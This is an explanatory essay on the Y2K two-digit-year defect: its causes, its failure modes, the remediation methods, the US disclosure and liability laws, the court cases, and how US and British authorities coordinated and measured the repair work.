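# Y2K remediation as a precedent for fixing a known software flaw before it strikes everywhere at once

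## The two-digit year and why it put so many systems at risk together

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a defect in software that stored or handled years without the century. A program that recorded 1968 as "68" could not distinguish the year 2000 from 1900, and might give wrong results as soon as it processed a date after 31 December 1999. In the 1990s companies and governments around the world searched their computer systems for such dates, repaired or replaced what would fail, and tested the result. This work was called remediation. The rollover was the moment a system's clock passed from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. A system was compliant if it could correctly handle dates before, during and after 2000.

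Thomas led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and later audited the Y2K programme of the UK's air traffic service. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), he notes that the problem differed from familiar software errors because it could make very many systems fail at the same time.

### Why programmers left out the century

In the early 1960s, memory was so expensive that saving two characters mattered. Core memory in the IBM 7094 mainframe cost around $1 a byte, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, and each digit of a year took up one byte. Programs and data were entered on punched cards that held 80 characters each. Disk space was also expensive. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) puts the lease of a single megabyte at about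 $175 a month in 1963 and gives a rough estimate of what short dates saved. Writing 05/28/1999 as 052899 saves four characters, two of them from the century. If dates filled as much as 3 per cent of all stored data, leaving out the "19" saved roughly 1 per cent of the total for every month the data was kept.

Developers did not expect these programs to last. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself in the 1960s and 1970s and had been proud of the space he saved by dropping the "19" from the year. It had not occurred to him or his colleagues that the code would run for more than a few years. According to the University of Pittsburgh's University Times, developers had in mind a lifetime of five to seven years.

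Storage then became cheap, but the two-digit year stayed, partly for commercial reasons. IBM's System/360 line of 1964 had room for four-digit years in its basic code, but Honeywell announced an inexpensive rival that could run programs written for IBM's older 1401, which used two-digit dates. IBM responded by making the System/360 emulate the 1401 as well, so customers kept their old programs and date format. COBOL, the main language of business computing, could hold a year of any length, but few programmers used more than two digits unless they had to, as the Mormon Church did for its genealogical records. The Pentagon required two digits in all its COBOL code.

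Each new program also had to exchange data with older ones. Its author could store four-digit years internally and convert them for exchange, but that added work and cost. As a result, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem observed, the problem spread when everyone had expected it to die out with the old equipment. Official standards did little to stop this. The National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988), the US federal rule for exchanging dates between systems, prescribed a four-digit year but let users omit the century wherever they took it as implied, and even allowed a one-digit year. A November 1998 revision, announced in *FIPS Announcements*, wrote the government's commitment to four-digit years into the standard a little over thirteen months before the rollover.

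Sources disagree about whether the two-digit year was a mistake. Invention & Technology defends the original choice as a rational use of scarce storage and treats its survival as normal, because a design that works stays in place until something forces it out. Thomas blames poor software engineering. He cites the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who argued that well-structured programs would have kept the representation of dates in one place, where a programmer could change it easily. Both can be right, because the price of storage was a good reason to keep two-digit years in files but didn't justify scattering the assumption "19" through thousands of lines of code.

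### What goes wrong in the year "00"

In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, lists calculations, comparisons and sorting as the three operations at risk. For example, a woman born in 1935 might claim a pension in 2000, after her birthday. Her file stores her birth year as 35, and the computer's clock supplies the current year as 00.

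The program should calculate her age as 2000 − 1935 = 65, but with two-digit years it calculates 00 − 35 = −35. What happens next depends on the code. One program treats the negative age as an error and stops. Another has no room to store the minus sign, so it drops it and records her age as 35. A third works in two digits and discards the borrow, which gives 65, the correct age, by luck. The age of 35 is probably the worst result because it looks reasonable. It passes any check for impossible values, and the system refuses her pension without showing an error message.

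Comparing two-digit years causes a different error. Suppose the program first checks that the date of the claim is later than the date of birth. Since 00 is less than 35, the claim appears to come from before she was born, and the program rejects it. The same test treats a credit card valid until 00 as if it had expired almost a century ago.

Two-digit years also put her contribution record in the wrong order. She started work in 1953, so the entries should run from 53 to 99, followed by 00. Sorting them in ascending order puts the entry for 2000 at the top of the list, ahead of her first job. A program that treats the last entry as the most recent will pick 1999, and it will do so again in 2001.

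### The other variants

The missing century turned up in hardware and firmware as well, and some related date errors had nothing to do with two-digit storage.

In personal computers, the problem was the clock. IBM's PC AT introduced a battery-powered chip that kept time while the machine was off, but the chip advanced only a two-digit year. The century was stored in a separate memory location, normally set to 19, which the chip did not update. At each start, the BIOS, the firmware that runs before the operating system, read the chip and passed on a date. Many later BIOS versions handled the new century correctly, some by treating years 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079. Others passed on wrong dates, and the DOS operating system reset the date to 1980 if it fell outside the range 1980 to 2099. New files then carried wrong dates and appeared at the wrong end of any list sorted by date.

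Thomas reports that on many of these machines, the owner only had to set the date once by hand. The Award 4.50 BIOS of 1994–95, however, accepted only dates from 1994 to 1999 and replaced any other date with one in 1994. No software could override this, so the owner had to change the BIOS or the computer. Rack-mounted PCs also controlled industrial equipment, so the fault affected more than offices.

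Factories also worried about programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that run machinery, traffic signals, building services and safety shutdown systems. Their firmware mostly used two-digit years. Their operating systems were usually proprietary, the devices attached to them sometimes relied on their own clocks, and the control programs often had no documentation. PLCs are a type of embedded system, a computer built into equipment such as a lift, a pump or a production line. British government figures cited by Thomas put the number of embedded systems distributed worldwide at around 7 billion in 1996, and research from 1997 found that around 5 per cent failed compliance tests. The rate was about 15 per cent in manufacturing and between 50 and 80 per cent for more sophisticated devices. A device that failed the test would not necessarily stop a machine, because some devices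 used the date only to show or print it.

Leap years were a separate source of error. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 had a 29 February and 1900 did not. A programmer who assumed that every fourth year is a leap year got 2000 right by luck, while one who knew the century exception but not the 400-year rule got it wrong. Thomas's teams never found a PC with this fault, though a miscount of the days in a leap year had already shut down an aluminium smelter at the end of 1996.

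Programmers had also given 99 and 00 meanings that had nothing to do with years. A record dated 99 sorts to the end of a file, so some programs used 99 to mark the last record. *Date Compression and Year 2000 Challenges* mentions 99 as an instruction to save a record forever. The value 00 could mark a record as invalid or to be skipped. Such codes brought the trouble forward to 1999, when real records began to carry the year 99. Many programs also had the century written into them as a constant 19, and many cheques, invoices and contracts had 19 printed on them.

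A program that kept only two digits of the year could fail even if the hardware clock supplied four. IBM's *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates*, a planning guide for its customers, warned that such a mismatch could occur at any level from microcode, the lowest layer of instructions in a processor, up to the application.

### One convention, millions of programs

A fleet-wide flaw is a defect present in very many running systems. A single trigger, the condition that turns a dormant flaw into a failure, can make them fail together. The simplest case is one product installed on many machines, where the supplier finds the flaw, writes one patch (a correction to software already in use) and sends it to every user.

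Some of the Y2K problem lay in single pieces of software with a great many users, such as Windows 95 and the Award BIOS. Most of it was spread across programs that different people had written for different purposes over some forty years, and that were alike mainly in that they handled dates. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem cites an estimate of 36 million programs and counts over 500 programming languages in use. The committee concluded that no universal repair could exist, because it would have to work in most of those languages and find every date in code written to no common plan, so each owner had to check each program.

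The shared habit also made the effects hard to foresee. The same 00 would reach all the programs, but as the pension example shows, two of them could respond to it in quite different ways. Some would crash, some would print an odd date and carry on, and others would fill a database with errors that might not be noticed for months.

Backup systems offered little protection against the date flaw. Hardware parts tend to wear out at random, so when one unit breaks, its twin is probably still working. But copying a program does not make the copies fail independently, because one cause can strike them all, as De Florio (2016) explains in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*. He quotes Brian Randell, who wrote in 1975 that software needs "redundancy of design" rather than more copies. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) makes the same point about deterministic bugs,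 which produce the same failure every time the same conditions occur. Such a bug is a single point of failure unless the backup runs different code. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, applied this to PLCs in a 1999 advisory that Thomas reproduces. It warned that a redundant controller would not help, because it had a similar design and the date would affect it just like the primary.

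Even a backup system running different code might not have protected against Y2K. Two teams working independently could both store the year as two digits, since that was how people wrote dates. A backup offered protection only if it handled dates differently, and its owner could not know that without examining it.

An organisation that had repaired its own systems was still at risk, because it exchanged data with others. The same advisory warned that wrong data fed into a newly repaired business system could corrupt the whole corporate database. IBM asked its customers to imagine utility companies cutting off their supply over bills that only appeared to be late. When breakdowns come one at a time, a firm can call in a contractor or rely on a supplier whose systems still work. With a common trigger, the contractor and the supplier could have the same problem on the same morning.

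### The plan of the work, and what everyone knew in advance

Neither IBM nor GAO thought the individual repairs difficult. The difficulty was the number of them and the connections between them, which made Y2K a problem of project management. GAO's guide divided the job into five phases:

1. Awareness: define the problem, win the support of senior management and set up a team.
2. Assessment: list the systems, identify the mission-critical ones (those without which the organisation cannot do its essential work) and decide what to repair first.
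3. Renovation: convert, replace or retire systems, and modify the interfaces between them.
4. Validation: test the converted and replaced systems, separately and together.
5. Implementation: put them into service, with contingency plans for exchanging data where necessary.

All US federal agencies followed this sequence, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. GAO wanted renovation finished by mid-1998, which left about eighteen months for the last two phases.

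People starting on this plan already knew the kind of defect, what would trigger it, and when. The defect was a year without its century, or one of the few related errors described above. The trigger for most programs was any date after 31 December 1999, whether it came from the clock or from a record. For the special codes and the leap-year error, it was other known dates. Programs that looked ahead, such as those for long mortgages, had met the trigger years early, but for everything that ran on the current date the deadline was the rollover, which no manager or government could postpone. The people starting this work did not know which of their own systems contained the flaw, or what each of those would do when the date came.

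## What made organisations act and share what they knew

### Warnings from 1958 to 1993

The American computer scientist Bob Bemer noticed the problem in 1958 while working on genealogical software. He spent the next twenty years trying to interest programmers, IBM, the US government and the International Organization for Standardization in it, with little success. He recommended, for example, that COBOL programmers declare years with four digits. Magazine articles about the problem appeared from 1970, and in 1984 Jerome and Marilyn Murray published a book about it, *Computers in Crisis*. Most programmers and managers took no notice until the mid-1990s.

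Brokers, unusually, began to deal with the problem in the 1980s, because they traded bonds that matured after 2000. By 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had reportedly spent over $20 million and hired 100 programmers. According to a December 1996 briefing for British parliamentarians, quoted by Thomas, the exchange had by then finished the job, which took seven years and cost $30 million.

The warning finally spread through "Doomsday 2000", a three-page article by the Canadian computer engineer Peter de Jager in the trade paper *Computerworld* in September 1993. De Jager had noticed the two-digit years on his first day as an operator at IBM, in 1977. When he told his managers, they said that nothing would happen for another 23 years and that he should relax, which by his own account he did. After the article he gave more than 2,000 media interviews, and in 1996 he testified before the US Congress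 and the Canadian parliament. He also ran a website that listed Y2K consultants and sold advertising, so critics could accuse him of profiting from the alarm.

### Why each manager waited

The answer de Jager got in 1977 made sense for the people who gave it. A manager running a payroll program with two-digit years in 1985, for example, would have had to spend money and programmers' time that year to convert it. The staff would have seen no improvement, and the changes might have introduced new errors. If a new system replaced the program in 1992, the money would have been wasted. If the program survived until 2000, the manager would probably have moved to another job by then. The manager would have had the same reasons to put off the work in 1986 and 1987.

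An organisation that converted its payroll data early also gained little while the bank receiving the data still expected two-digit years. Waiting could also be cheaper. The International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded, in a report that Thomas quotes, that late starters had an economic advantage because the countries most dependent on technology had started early and paid for the development of the repair tools. Nobody could count on this in advance, and in 1996 forecasters expected repairs to become more expensive as skilled programmers became scarce. If everyone had waited for cheap tools, no early customers would have paid for them.

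A fixed deadline eventually makes waiting irrational, but managers can tell when that point has arrived only if they know how long the repairs will take, and few knew. In May 1995, with four and a half years left, a survey of 535 public and private organisations in the UK found that 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 per cent of senior managers. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. Awareness in the computer department was not enough, because an audit of every system needed money and staff from across the organisation, and most of the people who could release them did not yet see the need.

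### Failures, auditors and certificates

The first failures were comical. Thomas repeats, with some caution, a story that in the late 1980s Marks & Spencer's stock control system rejected a delivery of tinned meat as nearly 90 years old. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States, aged 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her record gave her birth year as 88. An insurer sent renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900.

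Payment cards did more damage, since a card issued in 1997 could easily expire in 2000. Visa found that about 10 per cent of swipe-card machines could not handle the new dates. It asked its member banks to temporarily stop issuing cards that expired in "00", and later prepared to fine banks monthly until their machines worked. At that point, it estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide still could not accept the cards.

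Produce Palace, a grocery store in Warren, Michigan, was one of the shops affected. Its computer system broke down when customers began to pay with "00" cards. The trouble involved 11 cash registers, at least 200 service calls and many shoppers who walked out, according to *Time*. The owners alleged that the registers crashed over 100 times between April 1996 and May 1997, according to Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Lawsuits Begin* (1997).

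Such incidents persuaded people who heard about them, and auditors could also put pressure on companies that had never had a failure. An auditor who approves a company's accounts also has to judge whether the company can stay in business. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients that they could not approve the accounts on the usual basis without assurance that every business-critical system would work through the rollover. A qualified audit report could allow a bank to withdraw a company's line of credit, perhaps just when the company needed the money for repairs. This brought the matter before the directors even if the IT manager had not been able to. Thomas counts it among the main lessons of Y2K that changes to audit standards and regulation get the attention of boards.

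To satisfy the auditors, companies asked their suppliers for written assurances. These needed a common definition of compliance, and the British standards body BSI published one in January 1997. It had four rules:

- No value for the current date may interrupt operation.
- Functions that use dates must behave consistently before, during and after 2000.
- Every interface and every data store must give the century, either explicitly or by an unambiguous rule.
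- The year 2000 must count as a leap year.

Contracts and audit standards increasingly referred to these rules.

The demand for certificates also gave suppliers a sales opportunity, because customers who could not get a required certificate for an old machine had to replace it. Thomas reports that many suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades this way, and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. The auditors' pressure worked because they accepted no excuses, but this also meant that they treated a harmless device without a certificate the same as a dangerous one. How much Y2K spending went on unnecessary replacements is unknown.

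### Why suppliers kept quiet

A supplier that knew of a fault could save its customers a great deal by telling them. When the aluminium smelter shut down at the end of 1996, a sister plant in Tasmania was running the same software. The Tasmanian operators heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control and avoid the same failure, which saved millions of dollars. Some companies volunteered warnings. In June 1998 the building firm Bovis wrote to the owners of 870 buildings it had put up since 1984, warning that ventilation, heating or intruder alarms might fail.

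Company lawyers, however, saw such a letter as a risk. If it admitted a defect, a customer could use it as evidence in court. If it gave reassurance and the product then failed, the customer could sue over the false statement. Companies in various industries told US senators that this second risk made them reluctant to exchange information. Saying nothing looked safer but also carried legal risk. A suit in California accused seven computer retailers of failing to warn their customers, and one of them, Office Depot, settled in June 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Office Depot Settles Y2K Product Suit* (1999), the chain paid an undisclosed sum and agreed to put up signs in its 100 California stores urging shoppers to check whether their computers were compliant.

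### The disclosure law of 1998

The White House sent Congress a bill on 27 July 1998 to protect people who shared Y2K information in good faith, as Burton recounts in *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*. It became law on 19 October as the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). Congress stated in the act that fear of liability was hindering the exchange of information.

The Act dealt separately with admissions and mistakes. To protect an admission, a company had to put it in writing and label it a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". A customer who sued could not then use the document as proof that its contents were true. If a manufacturer wrote that its pump controller would fail in 2000, the customer had to prove the fault some other way, for example by testing the pump. The protection did not apply if the statement amounted to notice that the company would break a contract,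 and a judge could remove it in cases of fraud or bad faith. The Act barred a disclosure only as proof of its contents, and FindLaw's *Time Sensitive Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act Requirements* pointed out that a lawyer could presumably still use one to challenge a witness's credibility.

The protection for mistakes was wider and did not depend on the label. A customer who had relied on a false Y2K statement had to prove that it was material, and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. The customer needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases. An honest but careless error therefore brought no liability. A company could also safely pass on a supplier's statement if it did not know the statement was false and made clear that it had not checked it. This mattered because many companies based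 their own assurances on those of other companies.

Competitors received a temporary exemption from antitrust law that let them pool test results and solutions until July 2001. They still could not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts. Federal agencies could ask companies for Y2K information under a promise that nobody would publish the answers without consent or use them in a civil suit.

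The Act made Y2K statements less dependable. Customers needed suppliers to check their facts before speaking, but the Act encouraged suppliers to speak partly by removing the penalty for not checking. Congress limited the damage by leaving existing contracts and warranties in force, so a customer whose system failed could still sue over the failure itself. The Act also did not protect statements in a sales pitch to a consumer. Sellers of Y2K repair products and services who wanted protection for their sales claims had to warn buyers that the Act might reduce the buyers' legal rights. A careful business customer could still insist on having a promise of compliance in the contract.

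The Act applied only in cases under US law, but it also influenced companies abroad. SCL's *Year 2000 Statute in the USA* advised British businesses to consider labelling the Y2K statements on their websites as readiness disclosures, even if they did not sell directly into the United States.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act came late. It became law in October 1998, when organisations should already have been testing, according to GAO's timetable. Companies could label statements they had made since January 1996 as readiness disclosures, but had only 45 days to do so.

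### What companies had to tell investors

Sharing information with customers was voluntary, but listed companies had duties to their shareholders. In the summer of 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance that they should describe their state of readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. The SEC had also brought cases to push intermediaries in the securities markets to comply on time.

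Congress did not change these duties. The 1998 Act gave statements in SEC filings no protection from suits under the securities laws. If a company published the same sentence on its website and in its annual report, a customer misled by the website had to meet the stricter test of proof, while an investor misled by the report could sue under the ordinary rules. This gave companies a reason to be vaguer with investors than with customers, even though only the disclosure to investors was required.

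### The Y2K Act of 1999

The 1998 law gave companies some protection from suits over what they said about Y2K. Many businesses also wanted protection from suits over the failures themselves, and Congress provided some in the *Y2K Act*. President Clinton signed it on 20 July 1999, a little over five months before the rollover. It applied to suits filed after 1 January 1999 over failures that occurred before 2003.

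Suppose a shop's stock system failed in January 2000. Before suing for damages, the owner had to send the supplier a certified letter describing the defect, the loss and the remedy he wanted. The supplier then had 30 days to reply, and another 60 days to carry out any repair or mediation it offered. The owner could sue at once only if the supplier did not reply or proposed nothing.

Courts had to enforce written contracts strictly, including any clause disclaiming the supplier's warranties. The owner of a system could not recover losses that he could reasonably have avoided by using available information, including the supplier's published warnings. This gave suppliers another reason to disclose, since a company that told its customers about a fix could owe less to those who ignored it. Outside contract claims, a defendant generally paid only for its share of the blame. Punitive damages against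 individuals of modest means and organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees could not normally exceed $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was lower. A class action over a defective product could go ahead only if the defect was material for most members of the class.

The Act excluded claims for personal injury and wrongful death, and almost none of its provisions applied to securities claims. It also barred lenders from foreclosing on a home when a Y2K failure had delayed the mortgage payments, at least for the first few weeks.

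Congress defended the Act partly as a way to get repairs done. It found that people with technical skills were avoiding Y2K projects because they feared the cost of lawsuits, even baseless ones. Some supporters predicted that litigation would cost more than the failures.

Opponents of limits on liability thought that a company able to limit its losses in advance might decide that finding and fixing the fault was not worth the money. An earlier bill would have let a company that had broken its contract escape or reduce liability by showing that it had made reasonable efforts. Critics objected that this rewarded effort when the country needed working systems. They also doubted that it would stop frivolous suits, because people who bring hopeless claims do so whatever the liability rules. The critics had the stronger argument, and the final Act contained no such general defence. It also kept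 state rules that protect consumers and small firms from unconscionable, or grossly unfair, contract terms.

Clinton's *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act* (1999) called the Act "extraordinary, time-limited legislation" and asked courts to read it narrowly. He said his administration would watch for companies that had done little or nothing to repair their systems and then used the Act to defeat claims by people they had harmed. Route Fifty's *The Y2K Act promises more than it can deliver* (1999) expected each suit to produce smaller disputes about which parts of the Act applied. It also warned that contractors might use the Act's narrower definition of a defect to avoid paying for smaller faults in products they sold to the government. Federal purchasing rules required products to process dates accurately into the next century, but the Act in some contexts counted only a "material defect",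 one that substantially prevents a product from working as designed.

### The cases that reached court

Produce Palace sued the manufacturer and the installer of its registers in June 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *The Year 2000 Bug Is Likely to Infest Courtrooms Now* describes the suit as the first Y2K case in the United States. The court dismissed Produce Palace's contract claims against the manufacturer, with which it had no contract. The manufacturer still agreed in mediation to pay $250,000, and the installer paid $10,000.

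That was a good result for the time. McGhie Sang (2000), in *Battling over the Bug*, found that claimants had lost every US case decided by then, mostly because they had sued before suffering any damage. Buyers of Intuit's Quicken, a personal finance program, sued over the cost of an upgrade they had not yet bought. The program had not yet failed either, so the court dismissed their claims. A doctor sued IBM and the supplier of his medical software even though he had already received a free repair that worked.

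Buyers who waited for the damage could also lose their claims. A hotel owner had installed a reservation system in 1992 that could not record bookings for 2000 or later. The court held that the owner had sued too late, because the four-year limit for a warranty claim ran from delivery, or at the latest from the end of the one-year warranty. Another court rejected a claim over software with a 90-day warranty because the software would not go wrong until long after the warranty ended. A buyer's time to claim under the warranty could thus run out before there was any damage to show. The courts gave buyers very little help in forcing a supplier to repair a known defect before it took effect. Buyers gained more from settlements, several of which provided free upgrades.

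Litigants invoked the new law in few cases. The General Accounting Office's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) traced 95 suits that raised Y2K issues. Plaintiffs had filed 53 of them too early for the Act to apply. Parties invoked it in 18 of the remaining 42, and defendants did so first in 15 of those. They used it mainly to move cases from state to federal courts, to contest class actions and to insist on settlement procedures before a ruling. Most plaintiffs wanted the manufacturer to pay for replacing or upgrading a system.

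Some companies tried to apply the Act too broadly. When an insurer sued Xerox over whether its policy covered the cost of Y2K upgrades, Xerox said it would treat the complaint as the warning letter the Act required and asked the New York court to dismiss or suspend the case. The court refused, in a ruling reproduced by FindLaw.

The Act may have persuaded people to settle, or there may have been few failures worth suing over, so the small number of suits does not show whether the Act was worth having. A count of the letters that customers sent before suing would help distinguish the two explanations, but no public data on them exist. The 95 cases are also a minimum, since most courts did not record whether a suit involved Y2K.

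One later ruling suggests that suppliers had less to fear from openness than they thought. Lewis Tree Service bought a telephone system from AT&T in December 1994 for $41,532, under a contract that disclaimed all but a limited warranty and allowed twelve months for any claim. In February 1997 Lucent, which had taken over the business, stated on its website that its equipment was not compliant. The first complaint in the case followed in January 1999. In *Lewis Tree Service, Inc. v. Lucent Technologies Inc* (2002), a federal court in New York enforced the disclaimer, as the Y2K Act required, and held that all the contract claims were too late. The judge reasoned that even if the sellers had concealed the defect, they stopped when Lucent published it, and the customer had no excuse for waiting after that.

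## How governments coordinated the work

The two American laws made it safer to talk about Y2K and harder to sue over it, but neither required anyone to repair a system. Governments could order repairs in their own departments. They had much less power over states, local councils, hospitals and electricity companies, and none over other countries, so they coordinated mostly by persuasion.

### Orders and requests in Washington

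The US government started slowly. An interagency working group first met in late 1995, and a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996, according to GAO's review of the federal effort, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the budget and oversees agency management, set the early strategy. A senator then asked for a Y2K "czar", according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Three months later, in February 1998, President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order. Its chairman, John Koskinen, had been OMB's deputy director for management until 1997.

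Clinton set the goal that Y2K should disrupt no system critical to the government's work, and told agency heads to give the problem the highest priority. Koskinen oversaw their progress. Independent regulators, such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually keep clear of White House initiatives, so he had to ask them to join. He recalls in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* that they all agreed. He let each agency choose its member of the Council, but required someone who could make decisions on the spot because there was no time to check with headquarters.

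The states ran ten of the most important federal programmes, including food stamps, on their own computers. Koskinen invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting with the National Governors' Association. He reasoned that governors would find out who their coordinator was, and that a state without one would quickly appoint one to avoid embarrassment. He also told governors, mayors and company presidents that they didn't need to understand the problem, only to ask at every senior meeting how the Y2K work was going. Some asked him to join them, and he attended monthly meetings with the Secretary of Defense and the mayor of Washington, among others.

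GAO had recommended working with private industry sector by sector. In an afternoon, the Council listed 25 areas outside the federal government where computer failures would seriously harm the country, from electricity and finance to water treatment and pharmaceuticals. Koskinen then asked the national trade associations in each area to run a working group with a federal agency. Many replied that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but had never organised operations. The Council eventually had more than 25 groups, which worked with over 250 organisations. The Department of Energy, for example, tracked power companies' progress through the North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body.

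From January 1999, the groups published quarterly progress reports. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40 per cent finished would make the public panic. Koskinen argued that people would trust a low figure because a liar would claim to be done. They would then believe the industry when it reported that it had finished, he said.

However, the Council could not make companies answer. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that surveys by industry groups were the most common measure of compliance, and that the results of many never reached the public or the committee. Companies with poor results were reluctant to report them, despite the SEC's disclosure rules.

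The federal government could also offer its own agencies money and staff. In October 1998 Congress set aside $3.35 billion in emergency funds, which OMB released on request after giving Congress 15 days to consider each proposal. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* imply that OMB had released about four-fifths of the money by early April 1999. Koskinen said the money paid for needs that agencies discovered late in the work. Agencies could rehire retired federal employees for Y2K work without the usual cut in their salary or pension, and could pay programmers extra to stay.

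### Counting the compliant systems

OMB required the 24 major departments and agencies to report every quarter from May 1997. The headline figure was the share of their mission-critical systems that were compliant. GAO gives the first and last figures in the series, and its 1998 testimony to Congress gives the February and May figures for that year. The figures for early 1999 come from an OMB quarterly report, and Dorobek (1999) reported the November figure in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*.

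| Date of report | Mission-critical systems reported compliant |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| Following quarter, 1999 | 93% |
| November 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The share of systems that were ready rose by 19 percentage points in the first year. At that pace, about 70 per cent would have been ready at the rollover. The share then rose by 39 points in nine months, partly because a system counted as ready only once its repair was complete. Work done in 1997 might therefore not appear in the figures until late 1998.

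The agencies also came under more pressure. In early 1998 OMB moved its deadline for putting repaired systems into service from November 1999 to March 1999. It had already sorted the 24 agencies into three tiers, in which four showed too little evidence of progress, twelve gave cause for concern and eight seemed to be on course. From mid-1998 agencies in the two lower tiers had to report every month, and the Vice President and Koskinen met the leaders of those furthest behind. Only 13 agencies met the March deadline, but the rest still had nine months before the date change.

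Congressional committees held over 100 hearings on Y2K in four years, though Congress had no direct part in managing the repairs. The House subcommittee on government management graded each agency on a report card. The Department of Energy credited the report card with getting senior managers' attention. The government as a whole earned a B+ on the last one, in November 1999.

GAO gave Congress more than 160 reports and testimony statements on Y2K. In January 1998, for example, it found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had no central management for its Y2K work, no complete list of its mission-critical systems and no schedule. The FAA set up a programme office in response, and by September 1999 GAO rated its progress as excellent.

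GAO was less satisfied with the figures themselves. In March 1998, it said that OMB relied mostly on agencies' own reports, which nobody checked consistently. Independent agencies had not had to report every quarter, and OMB asked 31 of them for a first report only that month. Agencies replacing a system instead of repairing it had to report on the new system only if the replacement was at least two months late, although federal agencies had a poor record of delivering new systems on time. OMB had also not defined what completing a phase such as renovation required, so agencies could report unfinished phases as complete. By August 1998, GAO had found cases of agencies reporting the wrong compliance status for their systems to OMB.

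The percentages could also mislead when every entry was correct, because they counted systems, while the public depended on services. A veteran's disability payment, for example, went from the Department of Veterans Affairs' computers through the Treasury's to a bank. A failure at any point could stop the payment, however many other systems the agencies had repaired. In March 1999, OMB responded by naming 42 high-impact programmes, later 43, and giving each a lead agency. That agency had to bring together everyone involved in delivering the service. According to GAO, OMB also asked it to announce by the autumn that the service was ready from end to end.

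Agencies also had to identify their own mission-critical systems, so an agency could in principle have raised its completion percentage by removing an unfinished system from the list.

The figures from late 1999 are more trustworthy than those from 1998. By then inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs) and outside contractors were checking agencies' claims, and the Defense Department's auditors alone issued more than 200 reports. Exaggerating progress had also become riskier, because a false claim made in December 1999 could be exposed within weeks, whereas an agency that made one in early 1998 had well over a year to make it true.

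### Britain's two campaigns

Britain had two public campaigns. The first, Taskforce 2000, began in 1996 under the Conservative government as a joint venture of the trade ministry, the employers' organisation CBI and the software industry's trade association. It aimed to raise awareness among companies. The Labour government elected in 1997 wanted a better-funded body with full government backing, so it set up Action 2000 that September. Thomas reports that Action 2000 started with £1 million, which the government later raised to £17 million, and that the two bodies ran in parallel.

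Ministers made Action 2000 a private company so that small businesses would see it as independent of both the government and the computer industry, whose suppliers were using Y2K to sell upgrades. Its chairman, Don Cruickshank, was then the telecommunications regulator. Its services were free, but businesses that knew about the problem were slow to act. According to Action 2000's own research, published in the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), over a quarter of British businesses had still done nothing in March 1998, and 86 per cent of small and medium-sized firms were finished or on course by October 1999. A separate government scheme to train people in small firms attracted few takers until it dropped its fee, and then trained over 44,000.

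Action 2000's task soon grew to include essential services. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, hired the consultants Ernst & Young to map what the country depended on. They identified 58 main processes, over 1,000 smaller ones beneath them, and the links between them. Seven organisations had to work together to deliver criminal justice in England and Wales.

Action 2000 then brought the providers together in a National Infrastructure Forum, divided into 25 sectors. A "responsible body" in each sector commissioned an independent assessment, and Action 2000 published the results in newspaper advertisements, using a colour code. Blue meant the assessors had found no risk of material disruption.

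Ofwat, the regulator, was the responsible body for the water industry. It hired independent engineers, who examined documents, questioned operating staff and watched tests. They rated the whole industry amber in October 1998 and blue by June 1999.

Many government departments had felt unable to press companies because they had no legal power to demand information. Action 2000 had no such power either, but it offered help and made clear that it would publicly name any organisation that fell short. The threat worked because customers could read the results and because other companies in each sector were cooperating, so no company wanted to be the only one named.

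This was a stronger check than the American industry surveys because someone other than the company examined the evidence. Assessments varied somewhat, since each sector could design its own as long as it met a common benchmark. Ratings could also change suddenly. In July 1999, 6 per cent of English local authorities were rated blue and 93 per cent amber, and by October all were blue. As with the American percentages, an authority one step from finishing had the same amber rating as others with more to do.

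Each government department was responsible for its own repairs. A committee of ministers under Margaret Beckett set priorities from November 1997, and a team in the Cabinet Office sent all departments the same questionnaire and published their answers. The quality of the answers varied, and departments complained that the questionnaire left them no room to explain their circumstances. Ian Hugo of Taskforce 2000 nevertheless called the results the best data he had come across, partly because the questionnaire kept the same structure for two years while its details changed as the work progressed.

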